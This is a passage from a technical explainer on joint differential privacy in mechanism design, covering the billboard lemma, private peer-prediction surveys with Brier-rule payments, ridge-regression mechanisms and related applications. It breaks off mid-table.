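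These suggestions form an exact correlated equilibrium and are jointly private with ε = 0, because Ben's suggestion does not depend on Ann's report. Yet a sociable Ann should lie. If she is honest, she meets Ben half the time and gets 1 on average. If she claims to be unsociable and then does the opposite of her suggestion, she meets him every time and gets 5/4. Joint privacy does not limit what she can learn from her own suggestion, and lying gets her a more informative one. This example contradicts Pai and Roth's 2013 survey, which describes the same kind of recommender as deterring false reports too.

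The 2015 paper solves the problem for some games by computing a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is nearly the best response to what the others actually do. Learning more about their actions would then barely help her, so a lie could help her only by changing those actions, and joint privacy limits how much it can. With this stronger equilibrium, Kearns and colleagues prove that reporting honestly and following the recommended action is approximately optimal even if nobody can verify players' types.

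The paper gives an algorithm for large congestion games, in which a player's cost depends on how many people use each facility, such as a road. The algorithm simulates drivers who take turns, each switching routes if another route is substantially better according to noisy traffic counts. If the number of roads is fixed, the most a driver can gain by lying or disobeying again shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4). The paper leaves open whether unverified reports can work in all large games.

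### Charging electric cars

Engineers have used the same idea to discourage misreporting when devices share a resource. *Approximately Truthful Multi-Agent Optimization Using Cloud-Enforced Joint Differential Privacy* (Hale and Egerstedt, 2015) uses a trusted cloud computer to coordinate the devices and add noise to the messages it sends them. The noise limits how far a device can loosen the shared constraints in its own favour by misreporting its state.

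In the 2025 algorithm of Chen and colleagues, electric cars settle on a charging plan without a central computer, by exchanging noisy messages with their neighbours. An owner who wants to charge after midnight may understate her household's other electricity use before midnight and overstate it afterwards. The plan then moves other people's charging to the earlier hours, and she pays less for her own.

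Chen and colleagues prove that a lie can reduce an owner's cost by at most

η = K + 2εD,

where D is the largest possible size of her cost and K is a fixed amount, large enough to cover any change in her cost that her own charging schedule could cause. Stronger privacy reduces the second term but not K. Even at ε close to zero, therefore, the theorem doesn't rule out that a lie wins her a much better schedule. It limits only what she gains by changing other people's schedules, which is the same gap that the sociable Ann exploits. Truthfulness also costs accuracy. The bound on the plan's error contains a term proportional to 1/η² and another that remains however large η is.

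Chen and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cars in ten equal groups, using the specifications of real models, and let one group at a time misreport its household demand. The liars saved less than they did under an existing algorithm without noise. This is encouraging, but it does not test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns a single liar and each group had 10,000. They also acknowledge that without payments, owners may prefer not to take part.

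### Why a survey needs payments

Drivers and car owners care about the result of the computation. A driver who reports her true destination gets a route that takes her there, so she benefits directly from honesty. Participants in the survey have no such reason to be honest. In Pai and Roth's account of paid data collection, they care only about their payments and privacy, not about the published estimate. The analyst also cannot check their answers.

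A flat fee therefore gives Ann no reason to be honest, however strong the privacy. Privacy limits how much she can gain by lying, and the extra payment for honesty has to exceed that gain.

A payment can do this only if it depends on something related to Ann's true answer. The analyst does not know that answer, so the natural choice is to compare her report with other people's reports. Peer prediction, for example, pays her according to how well her report predicts theirs. But if the analyst pays everyone this way, Ann's report also affects the others' payments, and joint privacy requires that effect to be small.

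## How can payments depend on everyone's data without leaking it?

The analyst can compare Ann's report with everyone else's by first computing a differentially private summary of all the reports, and then paying each person by a formula that uses only that summary and that person's own report. The billboard lemma shows that these payments add nothing to the privacy loss from the summary. Peer prediction originally compared people two at a time, which does not give this guarantee.

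### Why comparing people in pairs leaks

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 for people who don't mind others learning their answers. The analyst picks a random partner for each participant and pays the participant by a fixed formula based on their two reports. In a simplified version, Ben gets $10 if his report matches his partner's and nothing otherwise. If Ben said yes, receives $10 and knows that his partner is Ann, he can be certain that she also said yes. Ghosh and colleagues call such payments "inherently disclosive".

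The payments can reveal Ann's answer even if the partners are kept secret. Suppose the other 999 participants all report no and then compare their payments. If Ann said no, they each get $10. If she said yes, anyone partnered with her gets nothing, and there is a 63 percent chance that this happens to at least one of them. Because this outcome has probability 0.63 in one case and zero in the other, the payment scheme violates joint differential privacy for every ε, unless δ is at least 0.63.

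The analyst could flip each report at random before comparing it with anyone else's, but at ε = 0.1 this would shrink Ben's reward for honesty to a twentieth of its size. Protecting a total takes far less noise, so Ghosh and colleagues compare each report with a noisy total.

### The billboard lemma

Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private computation that turns the list of reports D into a public message o. For each participant i, choose a function hᵢ before any reports arrive, and pay her

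πᵢ = hᵢ(Dᵢ, o),

where Dᵢ is her own report. The lemma states that the mechanism that publishes o and makes these payments is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private.

To prove it, take two lists D and D′ that differ only in Ann's report. Everyone else's report is the same in both, so we can treat those 999 reports as constants. Let g be the function that takes a message o and returns o together with the 999 payments that the others would receive. Because g does not use Ann's report, it is the same function for D and D′. What the others see is therefore g(M(D)) in one case and g(M(D′)) in the other. For any set S of things they could see, let T be the set of messages o for which g(o) is in S. Then

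Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ,

which is the joint privacy bound.

This is post-processing, except that g also uses the other people's reports. That is harmless because differential privacy already protects Ann from an observer who knows all of those reports. The argument would fail if g also returned Ann's own payment, because g would then have to use her report and would no longer be the same function in both cases. The lemma therefore gives joint privacy rather than standard privacy.

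The functions can differ from person to person, as in the version Cummings and colleagues use, and they can involve coin tosses that are independent of the data. The message can also be a long list. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the lemma to data that each person's device has already scrambled. A central computer can combine everyone else's scrambled data with Ann's true data to decide what she gets, and the result is jointly private.

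### Paying people in the survey

In the survey, the message is the noisy count of yes answers, say 307. To compare Ann with the others, the analyst needs an estimate that leaves her out. Ghosh and colleagues get one by subtracting her report from the noisy count and dividing by 999. If she said yes, the estimated share of yes answers among the others is 306/999, or 30.6 percent. For Ben, who said no, it is 307/999, or 30.7 percent.

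If s is this share, the analyst might, for example, pay $50 · s for a yes and $50 · (0.6 − s) for a no, or nothing if that amount is negative. Ann then receives $15.32 and Ben $14.63. Ghosh and colleagues instead use a scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by stating their true beliefs, but the privacy argument is the same for any formula fixed in advance.

Everyone who said yes receives $15.32, and everyone who said no receives $14.63. Anyone who knows the formula can work out both amounts from the published count. So if the other 999 participants pool their payments, they learn nothing about Ann beyond what they could learn from the count and their own reports. The count is private at ε = 0.1, so the survey as a whole is jointly private at ε = 0.1. Ann's own payment reveals her answer, so nobody else may see it.

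The analyst must use the same noisy count for everyone. If each person's payment used a count with fresh noise, the other participants could work out 999 noisy counts from their payments and average them. The average would typically be within 0.5 of the true count, which is usually close enough to reveal Ann's answer. By composition, the guarantee would weaken from ε = 0.1 to about ε = 100.

### What the lemma does not cover

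The lemma does not apply if Ben's payment uses anyone else's report directly. An analyst who wants to pay people more fairly might make this mistake by publishing the noisy count but calculating payments from the exact one. Under the formula above, each additional yes from someone else raises the payment for a yes by 5 cents, so any participant who said yes could work out the exact count from their payment. The other 999 participants could then pool their answers and subtract them from that count to find Ann's.

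The same problem arises if the analyst looks at the reports before choosing the formula, for instance to scale payments to the number of yes answers. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by basing the formula on the probability distribution that everyone knows in advance. An analyst who needs some fact about the reports can still use it, but has to add noise to it and count it as part of the message.

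### When the analyst uses several estimates

Subtracting Ann's report removes it from a count. Subtraction does not work for a regression, which fits a formula relating people's characteristics to their answers, because her data affects the fit in a more complicated way. With 1,000 participants, fitting a separate noisy model for each person, with only that person left out, would use Ann's data in 999 models, and her total privacy loss could be up to 999ε.

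Cummings and colleagues need only three noisy models. They randomly split the participants into two halves, fit one model to each half and one to the full sample, and publish only the full-sample model. They pay each person according to how well her report agrees with the model fit to the other half, which her report cannot have influenced.

The two half-sample models still count towards the privacy loss, because people may be able to learn about them from their payments. For the proof, we can imagine that all three models are on the billboard. Let o be the full-sample estimate and let o₁ and o₂ be the half-sample estimates, each computed with its own independent noise and each ε-differentially private. Suppose Ann is in the first half. Changing her data can change the probability density of any particular triple (o, o₁, o₂) by at most a factor of

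e^ε · e^ε · 1 = e^(2ε).

The first factor is for o and the second for o₁. The third is exactly 1 because o₂ does not use her data. For someone in the second half, the last two factors swap. The two half-sample models together therefore add ε to each person's privacy loss, not 2ε, and the full-sample model adds another ε. By the billboard lemma, the whole mechanism is 2ε-jointly private.

This calculation requires the analyst to split people into halves independently of the data. If the analyst sorted people by their answers, changing Ann's report could move her to the other half and affect all three estimates.

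The privacy loss from two noisy counts can reach the full 2ε. If the full count and the count for Ann's half both come out high, each is evidence that she said yes. If ε = 0.1 for each count, an observer who starts out 50 percent sure that she said yes can end up 55 percent sure, compared with 52.5 percent after one count.

Splitting the sample is wasteful for a simple count. The table compares three ways of publishing a total and paying each person based on an estimate that excludes their data. Each has a combined privacy loss of 0.1.

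| Method | Standard deviation of the noise in the published total |
|---|---|
| One noisy count, minus each person's own report | 14 people |
| Two noisy half-counts, added together for publication | 20 people |
| Two noisy half-counts and a separate noisy full count | 28 people |

The second method beats the third because adding two private counts is post-processing and costs nothing more.

### Where the billboard came from

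*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) defined the billboard model to allocate goods among people whose preferences differ and are secret. Its algorithm simulates an auction in which each good's price rises with a noisy count of the bids for it, and the billboard shows the history of prices. Each person can work out which good is hers from that history and her own preferences. Nobody pays the prices, which only steer people towards different goods. One person could affect the counts a great deal by bidding many times, so the algorithm limits this by stopping the auction early.

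In *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, Rogers and Roth (2013) coordinated drivers in a similar way, using noisy counts of the traffic on each road. Ghosh and colleagues credit the lemma to both papers. Hsu and colleagues point to an earlier example of the idea, a private recommendation system from 2009.

Hsu and colleagues also prefer the billboard to other jointly private designs because it needs no secure channel for sending results back to people, though participants still need a private way to submit their data. A paid survey benefits less, since Ann must receive her payment without anyone else seeing the amount. But she can use the published count to check that the analyst paid her correctly.

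### Does every jointly private mechanism use a billboard?

Most jointly differentially private algorithms, but not all, use a billboard, which is one public message that everyone can read. For some problems, a billboard is much less accurate than sending each person a separate private output. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches.

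In the main example, indexed mean estimation, each of n people has d yes-or-no characteristics, such as genetic markers, and wants to know how common one marker is in the population. Her choice of marker is also private. An algorithm with separate outputs can send each person a noisy estimate for her marker alone. Any n − 1 people who collude see at most n − 1 estimates, so the noise only has to protect that many numbers. A billboard has to be useful whichever markers people care about, so it needs estimates for most of the d markers, which take more noise to protect.

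The next table gives the error that privacy adds when d is much larger than n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column covers a related problem in which each person wants a rule that predicts a label from her chosen characteristic.

| Design | Squared error in estimating a share | Extra error rate in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs, joint privacy | 1/(ε²n) | 1/(ε√n) |
| Public billboard | d/(ε²n²) | √d/(εn) |

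With 1,000 people, 100,000 markers and ε = 1, the squared errors are about 0.001 and 0.1, which means typical errors of about 3 and 32 percentage points.

A better billboard algorithm would not close the gap. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that for ε up to 1 and a sufficiently small δ, any private billboard must have a squared error of at least order d/(ε²n²) once d exceeds some constant times n. This bound stops growing when it reaches a constant, because the error in a share is limited. They also prove that separate outputs must have a squared error of at least order 1/(ε²n) when d is at least of order n².

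The proof for billboards uses a hypothetical newcomer who contributed no data. Because the message is differentially private, its distribution would have been almost the same if she had replaced one of the participants. So if the message serves participants with an average error of α, it must serve a similar newcomer with an error of at most e^ε · α + δ. Producing a summary that works for people not yet seen is called metalearning, and it is hard here because the newcomer may care about any marker. Separate outputs avoid this difficulty because they do not have to be useful to a newcomer.

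The billboard is still a reasonable choice for the survey. The separation requires many more quantities than people, but the survey estimates only one share, which the analyst intends to publish anyway.

Researchers still use billboards when people receive individual outputs. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, an administrator can help only k people and wants to choose those with the lowest welfare scores. Publishing the list of recipients would reveal who is poor, so the administrator tells each person privately whether she will receive aid. The algorithm computes noisy counts of how many people score below each level and uses them to set a cut-off. A person receives aid if her score is below the cut-off, so the billboard lemma applies.

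Each decision depends only on the cut-off and one person's score, so the administrator cannot make the number of recipients exactly k. The algorithm sets the cut-off slightly low so that the total is unlikely to exceed the budget, which may leave some aid unused. This loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of the population, so it is negligible when k is a fixed share of a large population.

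The paper acknowledges that choosing recipients directly, without first estimating a cut-off, might be more efficient. It uses a cut-off because the administrator can publish it to explain why the allocation is fair.

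## How can an analyst survey a sensitive yes-or-no question?

The analyst can publish a noisy count of the answers and pay each participant according to how well her answer predicts what the others said. Ghosh and colleagues designed such a survey in 2014. It combines peer prediction, which gives people a reason to be honest when nobody can check their answers, with enough noise to make the whole survey jointly private.

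### Betting on other people's answers

Paying people to agree with one another gives anyone who expects to be in the minority a reason to lie. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004), the draft of their 2005 paper on peer prediction, gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 85 percent of buyers like it, and if it is bad, 45 percent do. A buyer who dislikes it concludes that it is probably bad, but she still expects 54 percent of the other buyers to like it. If the analyst pays her for agreeing with another buyer, she will say that she liked it.

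In peer prediction, the analyst pays for accurate predictions instead. A buyer who likes the product expects 71 percent of the others to like it, while a buyer who doesn't expects 54 percent. The analyst can therefore work out a prediction from each buyer's report, and she pays the buyer according to how well it predicts someone else's report. The buyer doesn't need to calculate anything. If the others are honest, an honest report gives the buyer the prediction she would have chosen herself.

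The same reasoning applies to the survey. Suppose everyone starts by thinking there is a three-in-four chance that 25 percent of people would truthfully say yes, and a one-in-four chance that 75 percent would. A participant whose answer is yes has some evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, she finds the two figures equally likely, so she expects 50 percent of the others to say yes. A participant whose answer is no gives the higher figure only a 10 percent chance and expects 30 percent to say yes.

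A yes implies a share of p₁ = 0.5, and a no implies a share of p₀ = 0.3. The analyst has to know both numbers in advance, but doesn't have to know which is the correct share.

### Why the truth earns more

To score the predictions, Ghosh and colleagues use the Brier rule, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts. Suppose a participant predicts that another person will say yes with probability q. The rule pays her 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if that person says yes and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if that person says no. If she believes that the probability is really p, she expects to earn

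B(p, q) = 1 − 2(p − 2pq + q²).

Predicting q = p earns 1 − 2p + 2p². Subtracting B(p, q) from this gives the amount she loses by making any other prediction:

B(p, p) − B(p, q) = 2(p − q)².

The loss is positive unless q equals p, so she does best by predicting her true belief. In the survey, her prediction can only be 0.3 or 0.5. If her true answer is yes and she says no, she replaces 0.5 with 0.3 and loses 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. Someone whose true answer is no loses the same amount by saying yes.

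The formula for B(p, q) is also linear in p, so the analyst can score a prediction against the share of yes answers among all other participants instead of one person's answer without changing the expected payment. Adding noise to that share doesn't change the expected payment either, because the noise is zero on average.

### The survey step by step

The survey works as follows.

1. The analyst asks each of n people for a yes or a no, and counts anyone who declines as a no.
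2. The analyst adds up the yes answers and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the total.
3. For each participant, the analyst subtracts her own report from the noisy total and divides by n − 1. The result, s, is an estimate of the share of yes answers among the others.
4. The analyst turns her report into a prediction, using p₁ for a yes and p₀ for a no.
5. The analyst pays her according to how well that prediction fits s, using a rescaled Brier rule. People who declined receive nothing.
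6. The analyst divides the noisy total by n and publishes the result.

If noise pushes an estimated share below 0 or above 1, the analyst sets it to 0 or 1, respectively. The survey is ε-jointly private by the billboard lemma.

### Setting the payments

The basic Brier rule has two shortcomings here. Its rewards bear no relation to anyone's privacy costs, and it assumes that all the others are honest. Ghosh and colleagues therefore pay

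ρ · [B(s − c, q − c) − d],

where q is the prediction that the participant's report implies. (Here c is a number in the payment formula, not a cost coefficient.) Let g be the gap p₁ − p₀, let α be the largest fraction of people whom the analyst expects to lie or stay out, and let β be the least that an honest participant should expect to earn. They set

c = (p₀ + p₁ − 1)/2,

d = 1/2 − (3/2)g² + 2αg,

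ρ = β / (2g² − 4αg).

The shift c puts the two predictions equally far from one half, so an honest yes and an honest no earn the same on average. The multiplier ρ makes the reward for honesty large enough, as the following calculation shows.

If everyone else is honest, a lie costs 2ρg² on average. Now let a fraction α of the others misreport. The share that a participant expects to see moves by at most α, and her payment changes by 2ρg for each unit of movement. In the worst case, her honest report earns 2ραg less and a lie earns 2ραg more. Honesty is then still ahead by

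2ρg² − 4ραg = β.

This works only if α is less than g/2, because otherwise the misreporters could cancel the whole advantage of honesty. The last number, d, lowers all payments equally, so that someone who lies earns at most zero on average and someone who tells the truth earns at least β.

In the example, g is 0.2, so α must be below 0.1. With α = 0.05, the formulas give c = −0.1, d = 0.46 and ρ = 25β. The payments simplify to β(10s − 3.5) for a yes answer and β(4.5 − 10s) for a no answer.

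| Share of yes answers that a participant expects among the others | Expected payment for a yes | Expected payment for a no |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.5β | 1.5β |
| 35% | 0 | β |
| 40% | 0.5β | 0.5β |
| 45% | β | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5β | −0.5β |

A participant whose true answer is yes expects 50 percent of the others to report yes if they are all honest, and at least 45 percent if one in twenty of them misreports. In both cases she does better by saying yes. At 40 percent the two answers pay the same, and below that she does better by lying.

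The gap g depends on how uncertain people are about the true share. In a large population, it equals the variance of their beliefs about that share, divided by m(1 − m), where m is the share they expect. If everyone knows the share is 30 percent, give or take 2 points, the gap is about 0.002. The survey then works only if fewer than one person in a thousand misreports. It therefore suits questions where participants don't know how others would answer.

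### Who tells the truth, and how accurate is the result?

The analyst chooses a threshold τ and sets β = ετ. A participant whose cost coefficient is at most τ has a privacy cost of at most ετ, and her expected payment for telling the truth covers it. If she lies or declines, her expected payment is at most zero. She therefore does best to tell the truth if the others below the threshold do too, which gives an exact Bayes–Nash equilibrium (η = 0). People above the threshold can do anything, and the analyst counts them all as possible misreporters.

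The threshold τ must meet two conditions. With probability at least 1 − φ/2, where φ is the failure probability, no more than a fraction α of the participants may have costs above τ. Each participant must also expect no more than a fraction α of the others to have costs above τ, whatever her own answer is. To choose τ, the analyst needs only a rough upper limit on people's costs. Setting τ too high wastes money but doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest.

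In this equilibrium, the published share differs from the true share among the n people by at most

α + ln(2/φ)/(εn)

with probability at least 1 − φ. The first term allows for people who lie or decline, and the second for the noise. The paper prints the second term with ln(δ/2), where δ is its symbol for the failure probability. This must be a misprint. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the printed formula would mean that adding noise makes the estimate more accurate. The proof itself uses the fact that Laplace noise of scale 1/ε exceeds t/ε in size with probability e^(−t). Setting that probability to φ/2 gives t = ln(2/φ).

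### What the survey costs

Take n = 10,000 and α = φ = 0.05. To get a total error of at most 2α, or 10 percentage points, Ghosh and colleagues suggest

ε = ln(1/φ)/(αn) = 3.0/500 ≈ 0.006.

The noise then averages 167 people, or 1.7 percentage points. The suggested ε of 0.006 is slightly too small for the paper's theorem, which requires ln(2/φ) and hence ε ≈ 0.0074. At 0.006, the estimate has up to a 7.5 percent chance of missing the 10-point target, instead of 5 percent. The figures below use 0.006.

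If privacy costs are linear in ε, the base payment β is ετ, and the base payments to n people total

nετ = ln(1/φ) · τ/α ≈ 60τ.

The total payment doesn't depend on the number of participants. With ten times as many people, the analyst can make ε ten times smaller and pay each person a tenth as much.

If the costs are quadratic, so that lying or declining saves a participant at most 4ε² times her cost coefficient, then β = 4ε²τ is enough. The total becomes

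4nε²τ = 4 ln(1/φ)² · τ/(α²n) ≈ 1.4τ,

which falls in proportion to 1/n. With 100,000 participants it would be about 0.14τ. The stricter choice of ε would raise the totals for 10,000 participants from 60τ and 1.4τ to 74τ and 2.2τ.

These are base payments, and honest people usually earn more, because the analyst has to allow for misreporters who may not exist. Ghosh and colleagues bound the true total by multiplying the base total by

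1 + 4α/(2(p₁ − p₀) − 4α).

In the example, this factor is 2. It grows quickly as α approaches its limit of 0.1, reaching 10 at α = 0.09. A smaller α brings the factor closer to 1 but requires a larger ε, and therefore larger base payments. For linear costs and a fixed τ, the bound on the total is lowest when α is a quarter of the gap, or 0.05 in this example.

The next table gives the amounts for τ = $200.

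| | Linear privacy costs | Quadratic privacy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Base payment β per person | $1.20 | 3 cents |
| Total of the base payments | $12,000 | $290 |
| Expected total if everyone is honest | $18,000 | $430 |
| Upper bound on the expected total | $24,000 | $570 |

A payment of a few cents would compensate a participant for her privacy cost but not for her time. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the cost of approaching people.

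Some payments can also be negative. With linear costs, a participant who says yes receives $12s − $4.20, and one who says no receives $5.40 − $12s. If the share is 25 percent, people who said no receive $2.40 and people who said yes owe $1.20. If it is 75 percent, those who said yes receive $4.80 and those who said no owe $3.60. An honest participant earns $1.80 on average whatever her answer, but she risks being charged. The paper defines payments as non-negative, but its formula does not guarantee this.

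Cancelling the charges would weaken the incentive to tell the truth. For someone whose true answer is yes, it would halve the average cost of a lie, from $2.40 to $1.20. Miller and colleagues describe a better solution, which is to add the same amount to every payment. This keeps the difference in pay between telling the truth and lying the same. Adding $6.60 to each payment would rule out charges at every possible share, but it would cost another $66,000. With quadratic costs, the same protection would cost about 16 cents per person, or $1,600 in total, and that total still falls as the survey grows.

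### When everyone lies together

Answering honestly is an equilibrium of this survey, but other equilibria pay participants more. If everybody says no, s is close to zero and each person receives $5.40, three times the honest average. Anyone who switched to yes would owe $4.20, so nobody has a reason to switch. If everybody says yes, each person receives $7.80. In both cases, the published count contains no information about anyone's true answer. Ghosh and colleagues admit that participants who can coordinate might choose such an equilibrium, and they leave the problem to future work.

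Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that peer prediction with yes-or-no answers has between seven and nine equilibria. Under their classification, the example has seven if we ignore privacy costs. In one of these equilibria, people whose true answer is "no" tell the truth, while people whose true answer is "yes" lie a fifth of the time.

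Kong and colleagues solve this by choosing a scoring rule under which honesty pays participants more than every other equilibrium except the two in which everyone gives the same answer, and then fining each participant whenever all the others agree. A participant can't affect her own fine, so it doesn't change which answer is best for her, but it makes the unanimous equilibria unattractive. The method needs enough participants that honest answers are unlikely to be unanimous. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough for one fairly unfavourable set of beliefs.

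Their proof does not cover a survey with privacy noise. A fine that depended on exact unanimity would violate joint privacy by revealing whether a single person had dissented. The analyst could instead fine people when the noisy count is close to zero or to n, but the proof would have to be adapted to this weaker test.

Coordinating answers also benefits a group only if it is large. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate how many people must collude before they gain by all giving the same answer. In their example with 100 participants, a group of 27 cannot gain on average, but a larger one can. For the survey of 10,000, their formula puts this limit at 2,000 people. If the plan must benefit both members whose true answer is yes and members whose true answer is no, the limit rises to about 2,860.

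Without the shift c, a group of just over 1,000 could gain by always saying no. However, Han and colleagues assume that colluders make their plans before they learn their own answers. This assumption fits workers who label images, but not patients who already know their diagnosis.

Some evidence suggests that people find the better-paid equilibria in practice. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews a 2014 experiment by Gao and others in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while workers who received a flat fee were more honest. The experiment made coordination easy because the workers could see the possible payoffs and learn over many rounds. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody had told the workers about the honest equilibrium. Coordination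 would be much harder in a single survey of 10,000 strangers.

### When people know more than their own answer

The payments are based on the assumption that everyone whose true answer is yes expects the same share of yes answers among the others, and likewise for everyone whose true answer is no. In the example, honesty is best only if people whose true answer is yes expect that share to be more than 40 percent and those whose true answer is no expect it to be less. A doctor who doesn't have the illness but treats many colleagues for it might expect 45 percent, and she would earn more by saying yes.

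This problem is likely to arise whenever a yes-or-no question simplifies something that varies by degree. If the question is whether someone drinks heavily, a person just over the threshold will probably expect fewer heavy drinkers than someone far over it. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies this situation for several other payment schemes.

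In their simplest case, the analyst pays two people if they give an essay the same rating, high or low. Each forms a numerical impression of the essay's quality, and the analyst asks them to answer "high" if that number is above 0.1. In their model, someone whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48 percent chance that the other person's is above 0.1, so she answers "low". Once people like her do this, those with slightly higher impressions have the same reason to switch, and eventually everyone answers "low".

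More elaborate schemes avoid this collapse, but Frongillo and colleagues find that they often have only one stable dividing line between the two answers, and the analyst cannot choose where it falls. Although they did not analyse the private survey, its break-even point of 40 percent creates the same temptation for people near the line.

Miller and colleagues suggest letting people report any additional information they have, ideally before they form their opinion. In a sensitive survey, this would give the analyst more private data to protect. Prelec's (2004) *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* proposes a method that also removes the need for the analyst to know p₀ and p₁. Participants give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. A private version would have to add noise to the predictions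 as well as the answers.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and finds the evidence for them too weak to recommend their use yet. Most tests of Prelec's method told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the payments worked. That statement alone made answers more accurate. In one experiment, people who had to donate part of their earnings gave 44 percent, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77 percent. Those told that honesty paid best said 47 percent. Such results show that people respond to the promise, but not whether they would respond to the payment formula itself.

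## Can the same approach fit a regression model?

The survey estimates a single share, but analysts often want to know how an answer varies with people's characteristics. In 2015, Cummings and colleagues extended the survey's method to linear regression, which estimates such relationships. Their mechanism becomes accurate, truthful and cheap as the number of participants grows without limit. At realistic sizes its guarantees are weak, and the payments in the main theorem are too small to motivate some people to be honest. Raising the payments fixes this incentive problem for very large samples.

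### Measured characteristics, unverified answers

Suppose a nurse measures each participant's blood pressure and asks how much she drinks. Let xᵢ be participant i's blood pressure, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let yᵢ be her true alcohol consumption, measured from the average. The model is

yᵢ = θ · xᵢ + zᵢ,

where the slope θ is what the analyst wants to know and zᵢ is individual variation that averages zero. With d characteristics, xᵢ and θ become lists of d numbers and θ · xᵢ becomes a weighted sum.

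A participant can lie about her drinking but not about her blood pressure. Joint privacy protects both, because blood pressure is also private and may indicate how much she drinks. The incentives and the accuracy depend on the model being right and on everyone knowing the probability distribution for θ in advance. The privacy guarantee is meant to hold even if the model is wrong.

### Least squares, ridge regression and bias

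The usual estimate of θ is the least-squares slope, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. With one characteristic it equals

Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. If nobody cared about privacy, the analyst could pay each participant according to how well her report agreed with a least-squares fit to everyone else's data. Honest reporting would then be an exact equilibrium, the squared error would fall at a rate of 1/n, and the payments could be as small as the analyst liked.

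The least-squares slope has unlimited sensitivity. Suppose all 1,000 participants had a rescaled blood pressure of 0.001. Then Σxᵢ² would be 0.001, and changing one person's answer by 1 would move the slope by 1. If everyone's value were 0.00001, the same change would move it by 100. Such data are very unlikely, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so no finite amount of noise is enough.

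Ridge regression solves this by adding a positive number γ to the denominator:

Σxᵢyᵢ / (γ + Σxᵢ²).

With several characteristics, the estimate is (γI + XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of characteristics, y is the list of answers and I is the identity matrix. Cummings and colleagues prove that changing one person's data moves the estimate by at most (4B + 2M)/γ, where B limits the size of the true coefficients and predictions, and M limits the individual variation.

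The proof has a small gap because it assumes that the fitted coefficients also stay within the limit B. Ridge regression does not ensure this, so the bound can fail for extreme datasets when n is very large. The analyst can restore the bound by considering only coefficients within the known range.

A larger γ means less noise, but it also biases the estimate towards zero, which can make the scoring rule reward lying. Suppose γ is a third of Σxᵢ², so that the ridge slope is three quarters of the true one on average. A participant with x = 1 whose honest report implies a slope of 0.6 then expects the analyst to compare her report with an estimate of about 0.45. The scoring rule deducts an amount proportional to the squared gap, which is 0.0225 if she is honest. If she understates her drinking so that her report implies a slope of 0.4, the squared gap is only 0.0025, so she does better by lying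 even if everyone else is honest.

Cummings and colleagues make the bias shrink as the sample grows, rather than removing it entirely. If people's characteristics vary enough in every direction, XᵀX grows in proportion to n, and the bias approaches zero as long as γ grows more slowly than n.

### The mechanism step by step

The mechanism uses the split-sample design described earlier. The analyst fits a separate model to each half of the participants and uses these two models to determine payments. The analyst also fits a model to the full sample and publishes it.

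1. The analyst fits all three models by ridge regression.
2. The analyst adds independent noise to each set of coefficients. The noise is a list v of d numbers with density proportional to e^(−γε‖v‖/(4B + 2M)), where ‖v‖ is its length. With one characteristic, this is ordinary Laplace noise.
3. For each participant, the analyst calculates two predictions of her answer. The prediction p uses her characteristics and the noisy coefficients from the other half. The prediction q uses her characteristics and the average value of θ that someone would expect after seeing only her data.
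4. The analyst pays her a − b(p − 2pq + q²).

Here a is a base payment and b sets the size of the reward for accuracy. As in the survey, if a participant's expected value of p is p̄, moving q away from p̄ lowers her expected payment by b(p̄ − q)². The mechanism is 2ε-jointly private by the earlier argument for split samples.

People with cost coefficients above the threshold τ again count as possible misreporters. The analyst can enter a refusal as a row of zeros, which the same sensitivity bound covers.

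### What can go wrong, and by how much

Three things separate the noisy estimate from the true θ: the privacy noise, false reports and the ridge bias. The noise averages zero, so it gives nobody a reason to lie. If at most a share α of participants misreport, they can shift the estimate by at most αn(4B + 2M)/γ. Cummings and colleagues combine this with the ridge bias to show that nobody below the threshold can gain more than

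η = b · [αn(4B + 2M)/γ + γB/(γ + n/(2(d + 2)))]² + τε²

by lying. The last term allows for the possibility that a lie spares her the whole privacy cost, which they assume is at most cε² for someone with cost coefficient c.

The choice of γ has to balance the three errors. A larger γ reduces the noise, which is about 1/(γε), and the effect of misreports, about αn/γ, but it increases the bias, about γ/n. Cummings and colleagues express all the settings in terms of one exponent, here called κ. With ε = n^(−1+κ), α = n^(−κ) and γ = n^(1−κ/2), each of the three errors is of order n^(−κ/2).

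The range of κ depends on how many people have very high privacy costs. Cummings and colleagues assume that the chance that a person's cost coefficient exceeds any value t is at most t^(−p), for some p greater than 1. (This p is unrelated to the prediction above.) The exponent κ must be below p/(2 + 2p), which is 1/3 when p = 2. The table shows the result for a million participants with κ = 0.3 and p = 2, with cost coefficients in dollars and constant factors left out.

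| Quantity | Order of magnitude | Value for a million participants |
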